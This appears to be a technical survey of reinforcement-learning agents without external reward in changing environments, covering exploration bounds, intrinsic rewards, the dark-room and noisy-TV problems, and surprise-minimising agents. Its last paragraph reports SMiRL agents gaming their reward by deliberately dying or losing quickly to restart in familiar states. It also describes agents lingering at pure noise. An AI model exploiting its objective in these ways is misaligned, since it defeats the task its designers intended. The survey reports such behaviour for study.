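# Agents without external reward in changing environments: behaviour, internal state and goals

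## What it means for an agent to have no reward, and what a regime shift is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that receives observations from its surroundings (the environment) and chooses actions that may change them. Reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error, usually gives the agent a number called the reward after each action and trains it to maximise the total. A designer writes the reward to suit a task, using points in a game or distance to a target, for example. Some agents get no such number, including exploration algorithms, simulated fish, robots and language models left running without instructions. In some of these cases, the environment changes while the agent acts. "No reward" covers several different arrangements, most of which still give the agent something to maximise or minimise.

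### A robot on a chessboard

A small robot moves on a board of 8 by 8 squares, coloured like a chessboard, with a wall round the edge. Its four actions are up, down, left and right. If it tries to move into the wall, it stays where it is. Its one sensor detects the colour of the square beneath it, so the observation is "white" or "black", while the state of the environment is the exact square the robot is on. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the robot has observed. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "pick one of the four actions at random".

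Suppose the robot starts on a random square and its sensor reads white, which leaves 32 possible squares. Any successful step changes the colour. If the robot then tries to move right and the sensor still reads white, it must have hit the right-hand wall, so it is on one of the four white squares in that column. A robot that keeps a list of the squares it could be on has a latent state, which means variables inside the agent that summarise its past and influence its next action or prediction. Most latent states are much harder to interpret than this list. In a neural network, they are usually vectors of numbers, and finding out what those numbers represent takes experiments.

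The standard formal description of such a set-up is the Markov decision process (MDP). *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the robot observes colours and not squares, it faces the partially observable version, which adds a probability $p(o|s)$ for each observation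 $o$ in each state $s$.

Removing $R$ from this description doesn't change how the board works, but it removes the ranking of policies, so "always go right" is no better or worse than "wander at random".

### Surprise and entropy

Many of the numbers used in place of a reward come from information theory. The surprise of an observation is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent's model gave it beforehand. Before the first reading on the board, "white" has probability 1/2 and so a surprise of 1 bit, while any one square has probability 1/64 and so a surprise of 6 bits, because $64 = 2^6$. The bump against the wall had probability 4/32, or 1/8, and so a surprise of 3 bits.

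Entropy is average surprise, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$. With all 64 squares equally likely, the entropy is 6 bits, the same as the surprise of learning any one of them. The two quantities usually differ. If an event has probability 1/64 and its only alternative has probability 63/64, the rare event still has a surprise of 6 bits, but the entropy is only about 0.12 bits because that event rarely happens. Surprise in this sense implies no feeling. It depends on the model as well as the world, so two robots with different forecasts can register different surprise at the same white square.

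### External and intrinsic reward

An external reward is a number supplied by the environment or the designer that scores how well the agent does a task. An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own experience, such as novelty or prediction error, and that training increases or decreases. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) distinguishes the two by their inputs: an intrinsic reward uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment.

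A reward signal that arises inside the agent can still count as extrinsic. Aubret and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for food because it is hungry. They class this motivation as extrinsic because the purpose of the search is to get food. In their account, an extrinsic reward is also a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. For example, a square that gives one point on the first visit still gives one point on the hundredth, whereas a reward for novelty falls as the square becomes familiar.

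Designers often combine intrinsic and external reward as a weighted sum, $r = \alpha r_{int} + \beta r_{ext}$, and can set either weight to zero. *Reward-free* here means without external reward; the agent may still have an intrinsic reward or a loss that measures prediction error. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding an intrinsic reward effectively changes the reward function of the MDP, and that if the addition persists, the trained policy can deviate from the best solution to the original problem.

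### Four meanings of "no objective"

Sometimes the reward comes late, and the designers know that a task is coming but not which one. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), the agent first explores an environment without reward and records what happens. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function, which an adversary may have picked, and has to compute a near-optimal policy from the recorded data. The stated objective is to do this after as few episodes of exploration as possible. During exploration, the algorithm sets itself artificial rewards of 1 for being in a particular state at a particular step and 0 otherwise, with a round of training for each such target. On the chessboard, it would practise reaching one square at step five, then another, until it could reach every square that is reachable with reasonable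 probability.

In other work, an intrinsic reward replaces the external one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses, among other rewards, one equal to the surprise of each observation, $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the forecast probability. An agent with this reward has an objective, just as a game-playing program does, but it has no task. Suppose one corner square of the board takes its colour from a new coin toss at every step. Once the robot knows where it is, every other square is predictable and gives no reward. The corner gives 1 bit per step indefinitely, so a robot trained on this reward has an incentive to go there and push against the wall. An observer who knew only that nobody had given the robot a task might mistake this behaviour for a spontaneous interest in the corner.

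A third possibility is that the agent only learns to predict, though calling such an agent "reward-free" can be misleading. An agent can lower its prediction error by improving its model or by going where prediction is easy, but it learns to do the second only if the error is used to train the policy. Pae (2026), in *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents*, trains an agent in a grid world without external reward. The training objective includes an actor term, which adjusts the policy to reduce the prediction error of the action just taken. This term is off for the first 12,000 of 48,000 training steps, so during that period nothing in the loss pushes the agent towards places where it errs less. Afterwards the actor term does, and by the definitions above, the negative of the prediction error is then an intrinsic reward. A follow-up, Pae (2026),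 in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, describes the same kind of agent as receiving no reward signal while a learned actor loss trains its policy. Both statements are true if "reward" means external reward.

Finally, an already trained model can run without a task, and nothing updates its parameters while it does. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write a policy of this type as $\pi_\theta(a|o,C)$, where the parameters $\theta$ stay fixed and the agent can adapt only through the context $C$, the record of its interaction so far. Their survey covers agents that have feedback to adapt to, which a model without a task may lack, but the mechanism is the same, so if the model's behaviour changes systematically during a run, the change comes through the context. The model's objective applied during its earlier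 training, which shaped the parameters to predict text and, usually, to produce answers that people or automatic checks scored well. A habit that appears when nobody has asked for anything may therefore be a residue of that training.

### When the environment changes

An environment is nonstationary when its rules or statistics change over time. Run and Ding make this exact by putting a time index on each part of the decision process (states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, observations) and asking whether any part that matters to decisions differs from one time to another. A regime shift is the case in which the change comes at some moment and the new rules then hold until the next change. *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) models it with a hidden variable that stays constant for a stretch, jumps without notice and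 stays constant again. The transition probabilities depend on this variable, and at test time the agent has to infer each jump from what happens to it. (Ecologists use "regime shift" for a large and lasting jump in the behaviour of a lake, say, which a smooth change outside may set off. Here the term refers to the agent's surroundings, and whether the agent itself then jumps, drifts or carries on is an open question each time.)

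A shift can affect the *transition rules*. Suppose somebody rewires the robot so that "left" moves it right and "right" moves it left. The robot can notice this only at a wall, because elsewhere every step flips the colour as before. Say its latent state correctly places it in the right-hand column. It tries to go left, and the colour stays the same. Under the old rules this was impossible, and an impossible observation has infinite surprise. Under a more cautious model, which allowed each step an independent 1 in 64 chance of slipping, the surprise would be 6 bits, or 12 bits in total if the same thing happened twice in a row. Run and Ding call an item of context valid if using it now improves, or at least preserves, decisions compared with ignoring it. Old evidence about what "left" does is no longer valid after the rewiring, but would become valid again if somebody restored the wiring.

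*Observation noise* can change while every action has the same effect as before. If the sensor begins to report colours at random on the left half of the board, each reading there carries 1 bit of surprise however good the model is. The robot will predict worse on that side, and if its policy responds to prediction error, it may also leave. The regimes in Pae's grid world differ only in observation noise.

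A regime shift can also change *whether actions have any effect*. If the motors are disconnected, the robot stays put whatever it does. Formally, this is also a change in the transition probabilities, but it needs separate treatment because the robot cannot recover by relearning which action does what. Belikov discusses measuring an agent's influence by the mutual information between its action and the next state, which is the entropy of the next state minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. In mid-board, with the four moves equally likely, this is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. With the motors off, it is zero. If it is calculated over colours instead of squares, it is zero in mid-board even with working motors, because all four moves change the colour in the same way. An agent with poor sensors can therefore have a lot of influence that it cannot observe.

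The last kind of change comes from *the other party to an interaction*. If a second robot shares the board and blocks whichever square it stands on, it is part of the first robot's environment. When it stops wandering and starts to follow the first robot, the first robot's transition probabilities change even though the board has not. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, note that when several agents learn together, transitions and rewards both change for each agent because they depend on the others' evolving behaviour. The agents also influence each other, and it may be hard to say when one regime ended.

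Shifts of all these kinds can be abrupt or gradual, can recur, and may or may not be announced. Run and Ding rightly insist on reporting these properties separately. A robot that receives a message about the rewired controls only has to use the message, while a robot that receives none has to detect the change from its own bumps, so success at one task is poor evidence of ability at the other.

### When only the agent's own reward changes

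An intrinsic reward can change even when the environment does not. A common exploration bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ counts the agent's visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus for a square is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the squares worth visiting change as the agent explores. Creus Castanyer and colleagues show that this makes the learning problem nonstationary for an agent that cannot observe the counts, and that the same problem arises whenever a learned model computes the bonus, since the model's weights change during training. They solve it by appending the counts to the agent's state, which makes the reward a fixed function of the larger state.

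Not every intrinsic reward fades. The coin-toss corner keeps giving the agent 1 bit of reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains the general reason, which is that some intrinsic rewards do not separate what the agent has yet to learn from randomness that no learning removes. Whether or not the reward fades, a change in behaviour after a regime shift is weak evidence that the shift caused it, unless a comparable run without the shift shows no such change.

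### Two questions for every case

When conditions change, an agent's behaviour and internal state can respond differently. For example, the robot may press the same buttons as before while its list of possible squares has become nonsense. If the internal state trails behind the change, it may only be lagging, and a slower change would close the gap. It may instead show hysteresis in the strict sense, which means that it depends on the direction of change however slowly the change comes.

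An agent is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of the outcome they bring about, and changes them when that outcome needs different actions. A robot that spends its time in the top right-hand corner might be goal-directed, or it might just keep pressing "up" and "right" and stay there because the walls stop it. If the left and right controls were swapped, a robot that just keeps pressing "up" and "right" would end up in the top left-hand corner.

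## Exploring before the reward is known

Designers rarely get a reward function right the first time, so they try one, watch what the agent does and adjust it. If they train the agent from scratch for each version, it has to interact with the environment again each time. In the reward-free set-up of Jin and colleagues, one set of recorded data serves every reward function chosen later. Random wandering is not a good enough way to collect that data, because in some environments a random walk needs exponentially many steps to reach the place where the reward turns out to be.

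Their theory assumes that the agent sees the exact state, so the chessboard robot now needs a sensor that identifies its square and not just the square's colour. Time is divided into episodes of $H$ steps, and the robot returns to a starting square after each episode.

### Practising every square

The algorithm begins with the artificial rewards described earlier, one for each pairing of a square with a step. For each of these targets, it runs EULER, an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm, for a fixed number of episodes. With 64 squares and 10 steps per episode, that makes 640 runs. EULER helps with targets that are hard to reach because its error shrinks along with the best achievable value. If even the best policy reaches a target only one time in a thousand, an algorithm with a fixed error of 0.01 could miss that target altogether.

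Each round produces a set of policies for reaching its target. The algorithm changes these policies only at the target square and step, where the robot now picks one of its four actions at random. The random choice is needed because the data have to cover all four actions, and the artificial reward depends only on reaching the target, not on what the robot does next.

Then the robot collects the data. For each of $N$ episodes it draws one policy at random from the whole collection, follows it to the end and records every state and action. Once exploration is over, a planner estimates the transition probabilities by counting:

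$$\hat P_h(s'|s,a)=\frac{N_h(s,a,s')}{N_h(s,a)}$$

Here $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the robot took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and the numerator is the number of those times that led to $s'$. When the planner receives a reward function, it uses the function and $\hat P$ to compute a policy, for example by value iteration. Value iteration works backwards from the last step and, in each state, picks the action with the highest expected remaining reward.

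The robot cannot collect good data about a state it can hardly ever reach, however much it practises. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it with probability at least $\delta$, and they ignore the others. They set $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the accuracy they want. Ignoring the other states loses less than $SH \times \delta \times H = \epsilon/2$ in total, because there are at most $SH$ pairs of state and step to ignore, the robot lands in each with probability below $\delta$, and a visit can lose at most the $H$ points available in an episode. For significant states, they prove that the data-collecting episodes take each action there at least $1/(2SAH)$ times as often as any policy could, where $A$ is the number of actions. On the board this fraction is only 1/5,120, but the guarantee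 holds for every significant square at once.

Without any external reward, a robot that does all this has had 640 objectives, one after another, each set by an intrinsic reward.

### How many episodes exploration takes

With probability at least $1-p$, the algorithm can supply a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best for any number of reward functions, even if somebody picks each one after seeing the results of the last. The number of exploration episodes it needs is at most

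$$c\left[\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S^4AH^7\iota^3}{\epsilon}\right],\qquad \iota=\log\frac{SAH}{p\,\epsilon}.$$

$S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in an episode's expected total reward. The chance of failure is $p$, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. Theorists usually quote only the first term because the second matters less as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, but the second may be larger on a real problem. Its ratio to the first is $S^2H^2\iota^2\epsilon$, which for the chessboard with $\epsilon = 1$ exceeds 400,000 even without the logarithmic factor $\iota^2$.

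Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound: any algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. When the agent knows the reward from the start, about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ are enough, so not knowing it multiplies the number of episodes by about $S$, or 64 on the board. An agent that knows the reward only has to learn a single number for each action, the average value of its consequences. If the reward could be anything, the agent has to learn how likely the action is to lead to each of the $S$ states. The proof uses an environment where this is unavoidable. From one state, every action leads to many final states with nearly equal probabilities, and the rewards on the final states can be chosen so that each small difference in those probabilities matters. The environment contains many copies of that state, reached through a branching tree. The proof needs rewards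 of every kind, so it doesn't settle whether fewer episodes would be enough if the reward came from a short list fixed in advance.

The upper and lower bounds match in $S$, $A$ and $\epsilon$, up to logarithms and the smaller term, but differ by a factor of $H^3$. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the excess to the algorithm practising one state at a time. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the separate rounds and sends the agent wherever its estimates are still too uncertain for some policy under some reward. Ménard and colleagues refine this further by replacing the usual bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action tried $n$ times with $1/n$, which saves another factor of $H$. After 100 tries, the bonus is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

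### When the rules change after exploration

The proof relies on the fact that, for every policy and every reward function, the value computed from $\hat P$ is within $\epsilon$ of the policy's value in the environment the robot explored. The planner's estimates for the best policy and for its own policy may therefore each be off by $\epsilon$, and it may lose another $\epsilon$ if its optimisation is only approximate. This guarantee does not cover a regime shift. After one, $\hat P$ accurately describes rules that no longer hold, and longer exploration before the shift would only have made it describe them more accurately.

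The guarantee still holds if the rules switch at step 5 of every episode, because the planner keeps separate counts for each step. It doesn't cover changes between episodes. If somebody swaps the robot's left and right controls halfway through data collection, the planner will estimate from its counts that "left" goes left about half the time and right the other half, which was not true before or after the swap. The algorithm has no test that would detect this error.

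The damage from a small shift has a limit, which follows from a standard result called the simulation lemma. It bounds how much the value of one policy can differ between two environments with similar rules. Take episodes of 10 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and suppose that the shift moves each next-state distribution by a total variation distance of 0.05. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so at most 5% of the probability has gone to different states. The first move then goes astray with probability up to 0.05, with 9 rewards still to come. The second can put 8 at risk, and the last none. The value of a fixed policy can therefore differ by up to

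$$0.05\times(9+8+\dots+1+0)=0.05\times45=2.25$$

out of 10.

This bound counts some failures twice, because an episode can go wrong for the first time only once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the probability that nothing has yet gone wrong, which is at least $0.95^t$ after $t$ moves. This lowers the bound to about 1.97, and an example shows that no smaller bound would be correct. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step for staying on a certain square, and after the shift it has a 5% chance at each step of falling into a hole where it earns nothing. Its expected total drops from 10 to $1+0.95+\dots+0.95^9$, or about 8.03, which is a loss of about 1.97.

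A designer may care more about how much worse the old plan is than the best plan for the new rules. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the same-policy difference, so the bound here is just under 4 points. Swapping two controls is a far bigger change, with a total variation distance of 1 for those actions in mid-board. The bound for a fixed policy is then 9 points out of 10, which guarantees only the reward the robot collects before its first move. All these figures are worst cases, and a plan that uses only "up" and "down" would lose nothing.

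The swap also affects the practice policies. A stored policy for reaching the top right-hand square presses "right" whenever the robot is to the left of the target. With the controls swapped, this pushes the robot against the left-hand wall until the episode ends. More practice with the artificial reward could correct this, but the policy stays fixed without it. The system is therefore goal-directed towards that square, in the sense used here, only while it is practising.

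### Theory for rules that keep changing

Little theory exists on reward-free learning under changing dynamics. No theorem could protect a plan against an arbitrary change after the last exploration episode, since the data contain no information about it. A change during exploration is more tractable, and the closest work on this is *Autonomous exploration for navigating in non-stationary CMPs* (Gajane, Ortner and colleagues, 2019). A CMP, or controlled Markov process, is an MDP without the reward. The agent starts from a fixed state, can always reset to it, and must know a route to every state that it can discover within about $L$ steps. The transition rules may change abruptly and without notice. The aim is to limit the number of time steps during which the agent lacks a good set of routes for the current rules.

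An agent that has mapped only part of its environment cannot tell whether the rules have changed. If it finds that it can reach a new square, a wall may have just come down, or the agent may not have looked there before. Gajane and colleagues' algorithm, MNM, therefore runs several copies of an ordinary exploration algorithm in turn, each started at a different time and learning only from its own turns. A copy started after a change has no outdated data. The number of copies and the time each one gets both grow as the square root of the time elapsed, so after 100 turns there are ten copies that have had ten turns each. The first copy to finish supplies a map. MNM keeps testing that map, deletes routes that fail too often, adds states that have become reachable, and starts again if a new exploration takes longer than expected.

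Gajane and colleagues prove that the number of exploration steps grows at most with the square of the number of regimes. The main term of their bound is the square of the number of steps needed to explore every regime once, so the bound is large even when nothing ever changes. For the chessboard, with a reset button, a corner start, $L = 14$ and routes allowed to take twice that long, it is more than $10^{21}$ steps before logarithmic factors. A real run might be far shorter. They prove no lower bound, so nobody knows how many of these steps are unavoidable. Their agent also learns only routes to places, while Jin and colleagues' agent can plan for any reward.

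Other work usually has either changing rules or a missing reward, and seldom both. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets transitions change between episodes and measures the total change by summing the largest change from each episode to the next, but its agent receives a reward at every step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the separate exploration and planning phases but assumes the same fixed transition law for both. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Nonstationary Low-Rank MDPs* (2023) combines changing rules with a delayed reward. The rules stay fixed for a round of several episodes and may then change adversarially. The agent learns the reward only when the round ends, so it explores each round without knowing the reward, and what it finds can help only in later rounds.

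Exploration policies may remain useful after a shift even when the model and the plan do not. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) studies agents trained in an inaccurate simulator and then moved to the real environment, which is a kind of regime shift. A policy that solves the task in the simulator will often fail outside it, but policies that explore well in the simulator may still explore well. The method therefore transfers the exploration policies, adds some random exploration and learns the task from the new data. The robot would keep its practice policies and discard $\hat P$, but it would still need to collect new data after the change.

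*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) trains agents on goals that the system generates at the edge of what the agent can achieve after a few episodes of adaptation. In a family of grid worlds, this pre-training improved exploration and adaptation under transition rules, maps and objectives that were new to the agent. The result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee similar gains under shifts unlike those tested.

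### The alarm and the display

Jin and colleagues build their artificial rewards so that the data will suit any later task. Most intrinsic rewards have no such proof behind them, and designers hope that an agent seeking novelty or surprise will pick up useful knowledge on the way. Viteri and colleagues examine that hope with an imaginary machine. It has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. "Inspect" tells it whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off. "Play" keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with a digit that the agent controls and a colour decided by a fair coin. The agent knows this rule from the beginning. In both modes it can hear the alarm if it rings. (Since the ring comes at an unannounced moment, inspecting is rather like asking whether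 a regime shift lies ahead.)

To compare the two choices, Viteri and colleagues ask whether someone holding the record of one policy could use it to fake the record of another. The faker may toss coins and may use a longer record than the one to be faked. The procedure has to work in every possible world, meaning every possible alarm time including "never", without knowing which is the actual one. Formally, the error in reproducing a target record $T$ from a record $E$ is

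$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\,\sup_Q\,d_{TV}\big((GE)(Q),\,T(Q)\big),$$

where $Q$ ranges over the worlds, $G$ over the faking procedures, and $d_{TV}$ is total variation distance. The formula takes the best procedure and scores it in the world where it does worst. One policy explores strictly better than another if its record can reproduce the other's as closely as desired, given enough time, while the reverse is impossible.

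By this standard, inspecting is strictly better than playing. The inspector has the alarm record and can simulate the display by tossing a coin for the colours. The player would have to simulate the answer to "will it ever ring?" However long the alarm has been silent, a world in which it never rings and a world in which it rings tomorrow have produced identical records. Any procedure therefore gives the same answers in both worlds and has an error of at least 1/2 in one of them. In general, an agent that inspects with probability $s$ has an error of $(1-s)/2$.

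Three common kinds of intrinsic reward nevertheless favour play:

- A *count-based* bonus pays $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ for an observation seen $n$ times before. An inspector sees at most two observations other than "nothing", while the display keeps supplying several kinds. Over 64 steps, the inspector can collect at most 18 in total, and an agent that always plays collects at least 18.27. For that horizon and every longer finite one, every optimal policy skips inspection.
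- A *prediction-error* reward pays for surprise. The first observation is worth an average of 2 bits in either mode, because four outcomes are equally likely. From then on, each colour on the display is worth 1 bit to the player and a dark display is worth nothing. The result holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so making the agent more patient does not help.
- *Empowerment* pays for influence over what the agent observes, again measured by mutual information. A player can choose the digit, which is worth 1 bit whenever the display is due to respond. An inspector has no influence over anything it can observe, and a policy that maximises either average or discounted empowerment never inspects.

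In each case the agent is rewarded for something other than learning about the world. Like the coin tosses in the robot's corner, the colours are unpredictable, but the agent already knows all there is to know about them. The empowerment-maximising agent's choice may even be sensible if the aim is to keep control of something, but it is poor exploration because the agent can work out what the buttons would do without pressing them.

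Viteri and colleagues test some other objectives in separate, smaller environments, where one action reveals an unknown bit and another gives a random result. The maximum occupancy principle rewards variety in actions and in the states that follow. Its optimal policy reads the bit with probability 1/3. Reading has one possible outcome and the random action has two, and variety is greatest when all three are equally likely. Maximising the entropy of the states visited does worse, because every optimal policy takes the random action and stays where it lands, which leaves an error of 1/2. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning distinguishable skills, reads the bit at most half the time.

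Jin and colleagues noted that a policy which exactly maximises state entropy covers an environment about as well as their own exploratory policy. This is compatible with Viteri and colleagues' finding because the settings differ. Jin and colleagues' agent starts afresh every episode and tries every action in every state it can reach, so it could inspect in one episode and play in another. The agents in Viteri and colleagues' examples have only one life, and their first move is irreversible.

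Their results also concern optimal policies, not learning. An agent in training may inspect many times before it settles on play, and its training history would then contain the answer even though it never inspects under its final policy. The proofs show what each reward favours when optimisation succeeds, but a learning algorithm may never find the optimal policy.

### Rewards for changes of belief

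Another approach rewards the agent for learning which world it is in. The agent starts with a probability for each possible world and updates these probabilities after every observation. The information-gain reward is the expected fall in their entropy, and the Brier reward is the sum of their squared changes. Viteri and colleagues prove that every strict improvement in exploration increases the undiscounted total of both rewards over time, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds and each starts with a nonzero probability. The same is true of any reward whose total over time is the expected increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the probabilities.

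The guarantee fails for the alarm, which has infinitely many possible worlds, one for each delay. With discounting, or over any finite number of steps, both rewards favour inspection. Over an unlimited future without discounting, all policies tie at 2 bits of information, because an agent that only waits becomes ever more confident that a silent alarm will stay silent. Its average uncertainty goes to zero, although it never rules out a later ring in finite time.

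Other belief rewards that look similar can fail even with finitely many worlds. Suppose an agent can either see four unknown bits at once or see three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the sum of the absolute changes in belief gives 1.875 for the first and 3 for the second, because it counts each successive change. A reward based on Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, also favours the second option. Both rewards lead the agent to inspect in the alarm environment, so success in one test is weak evidence of success in another. Compression progress, which rewards finding a shorter description of past data, can also fail. Suppose one of two buttons reveals the world and the other gives a random bit. If the compressor is fixed before the buttons are assigned,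 then for one of the two assignments, at least one optimal policy presses the uninformative button.

Viteri and colleagues construct a score that respects every strict improvement for any set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, one for each possible record, which measure how badly a policy's own record would reproduce that record. They also show that no algorithm can compute such a score in general, even with only two simple deterministic worlds. In a small planning study with 22 sets of worlds, choosing policies by a computable version of the score gave lower error than choosing them by the Brier reward in 18 sets, equal error in two and higher error in two. However, they designed that comparison after looking at the cases, and their method had no wins over the Brier reward in an earlier test with criteria fixed beforehand.

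## Agents that avoid surprise and agents that seek it

An agent rewarded for surprise stays at the coloured display in the alarm environment, where it has nothing left to learn. Reversing the sign of the reward rewards the agent for avoiding surprise. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents on this reversed reward in *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning). The agents learned to play Tetris and to stop a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff, although they weren't rewarded for either. In a maze where nothing moves, an agent trained on the same reward stands still.

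### The two rewards

Both rewards use a density model, $p_\theta(s)$, which estimates how often the agent has been in each state during the current episode. When an action leads to state $s_{t+1}$, the surprise-minimising agent and the surprise-maximising agent receive

$$r_{\min}=\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1}),\qquad r_{\max}=-\log p_{\theta_t}(s_{t+1}).$$

The agent then adds the new state to its record and refits $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded states most probable. Each episode starts with an empty record.

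For Tetris, Berseth and colleagues treat each cell of the board as a separate yes-or-no variable, so refitting only requires counting how often each cell has been full. If a cell held a block in 2 of the first 10 steps, its probability of being full is 0.2. At the next step, that cell adds $\log_2 0.8$, or −0.32, to the minimiser's reward if it is empty, and $\log_2 0.2$, or −2.32, if it is full. The reward is the sum over all cells. For continuous quantities such as joint angles, the agent fits a mean and a variance instead.

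The policy receives $\theta_t$ and the step number as inputs, along with the state. This makes the reward a fixed function of a larger state. Creus Castanyer and colleagues later applied the same remedy to visit counts. The extra inputs also let the agent plan for changes in its own record. An unfamiliar state lowers the reward at first, but it becomes more familiar each time the agent returns, so settling in a good place may make up for the initial loss.

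Average surprise under any model is at least as large as the true entropy of the states visited. An agent that lowers its average surprise far enough must therefore lower the entropy too. Raising average surprise does not necessarily raise the entropy, because average surprise also rises when the model fits badly.

In both formulas, surprise measures how unfamiliar a state is, and a state can be unfamiliar without being hard to predict. If the chessboard robot tours the board in a fixed order, it can predict each square exactly. But each square makes up only 1/64 of its record, so each step still has a surprise of about 6 bits. Many curiosity methods instead reward a model's error in predicting the next observation from the current observation and action. Once the model had learned the route, the robot would get no reward for the tour.

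### The dark room and the noisy television

The surprise minimiser can fail by finding a place where nothing happens and staying there. Researchers call this the dark-room problem. On the chessboard, any square will do if the robot can stay put, for example by pushing against a wall. The record soon gives that square a probability near 1, and the reward approaches $\log 1 = 0$, the highest value possible when the states are discrete. (A predicting agent can fall into a milder version by settling in a low-noise zone.)

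Karl Friston and colleagues hold that organisms minimise surprise, which raises the question of why organisms don't simply stay in a dark room. Their answer, as described in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), is that an organism has built-in expectations about what a creature of its kind experiences, so going hungry in a dark room would be surprising. An agent that starts each episode with an empty record has no such expectations.

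The opposite failure is the noisy-television problem, in which an agent that seeks surprise keeps watching randomness it can't learn from. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a television that is already on from one the agent turns on itself, for example with a remote control.

How strongly noise attracts an agent depends on which kind of surprise its reward measures. A robot rewarded for prediction error goes to the coin-toss corner and stays there. A robot rewarded for unfamiliar states does better by touring the board. Its best routine adds one extra step in the random corner on each lap, so it spends 2 of every 65 steps there. This makes the 65 combinations of square and colour equally frequent and yields just over 6 bits per step. If the coin is replaced with a screen that shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures, the best routine spends 1,024 steps at the screen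 for every lap of the other 63 squares, which is 94% of the robot's time. Camera images full of static have far more than 1,024 variants, so they would take up an even larger share.

### Why unstable environments produce skills

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events keep creating new situations even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In Tetris, pieces keep arriving whatever the agent does, and a growing stack fills cells that have usually been empty. Clearing rows returns the board to low, familiar patterns. An agent that minimises surprise therefore has a reason to clear rows, while one that maximises surprise can let the pieces pile up in new arrangements.

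The Tetris board was 4 cells wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. In one task, the humanoid started out sliding towards a cliff at 1 metre per second and learned to brace itself at the edge. It also learned to jump forwards on a treadmill moving backwards, and to stay on a pedestal despite being pushed and having boxes thrown at it.

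Berseth and colleagues compared these agents with two that seek novelty. One was rewarded for prediction error. The other used random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network and rewards the agent where the copy is poor. In Tetris, the novelty-seeking agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse during training. In the humanoid task, they jumped off the cliff. The game results are averages over 6 runs with different random seeds, and the humanoid results are averages over 12.

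Berseth and colleagues measure an environment's instability by adding the changes in state entropy that RND and SMiRL each produce relative to a random policy. A strongly negative total indicates an unstable environment. In Tetris, RND raised entropy by 1.5 and SMiRL lowered it by 11.9, for a total of about −10.4. In the Atari game Berzerk, the changes were +17.2 and −2.9, for a total of +14.3. Because the total includes SMiRL's own result, it is better evidence of where SMiRL has reduced entropy than of where it will.

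The designers also had to stop the agents from dying to avoid surprise. In Doom, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a new one would begin in a familiar state. Berseth and colleagues switched on "god mode" to prevent this. Their Tetris agent similarly learned to lose quickly by stacking pieces in one tower, so they made the board reset after a loss while the episode and the record continued. The reward alone therefore did not produce all of the survival skills, because the designers had first removed some easy ways to avoid surprise. With fixed-length episodes, the humanoid still learned to fall less on the cliff and the pedestal, but the treadmill became difficult.

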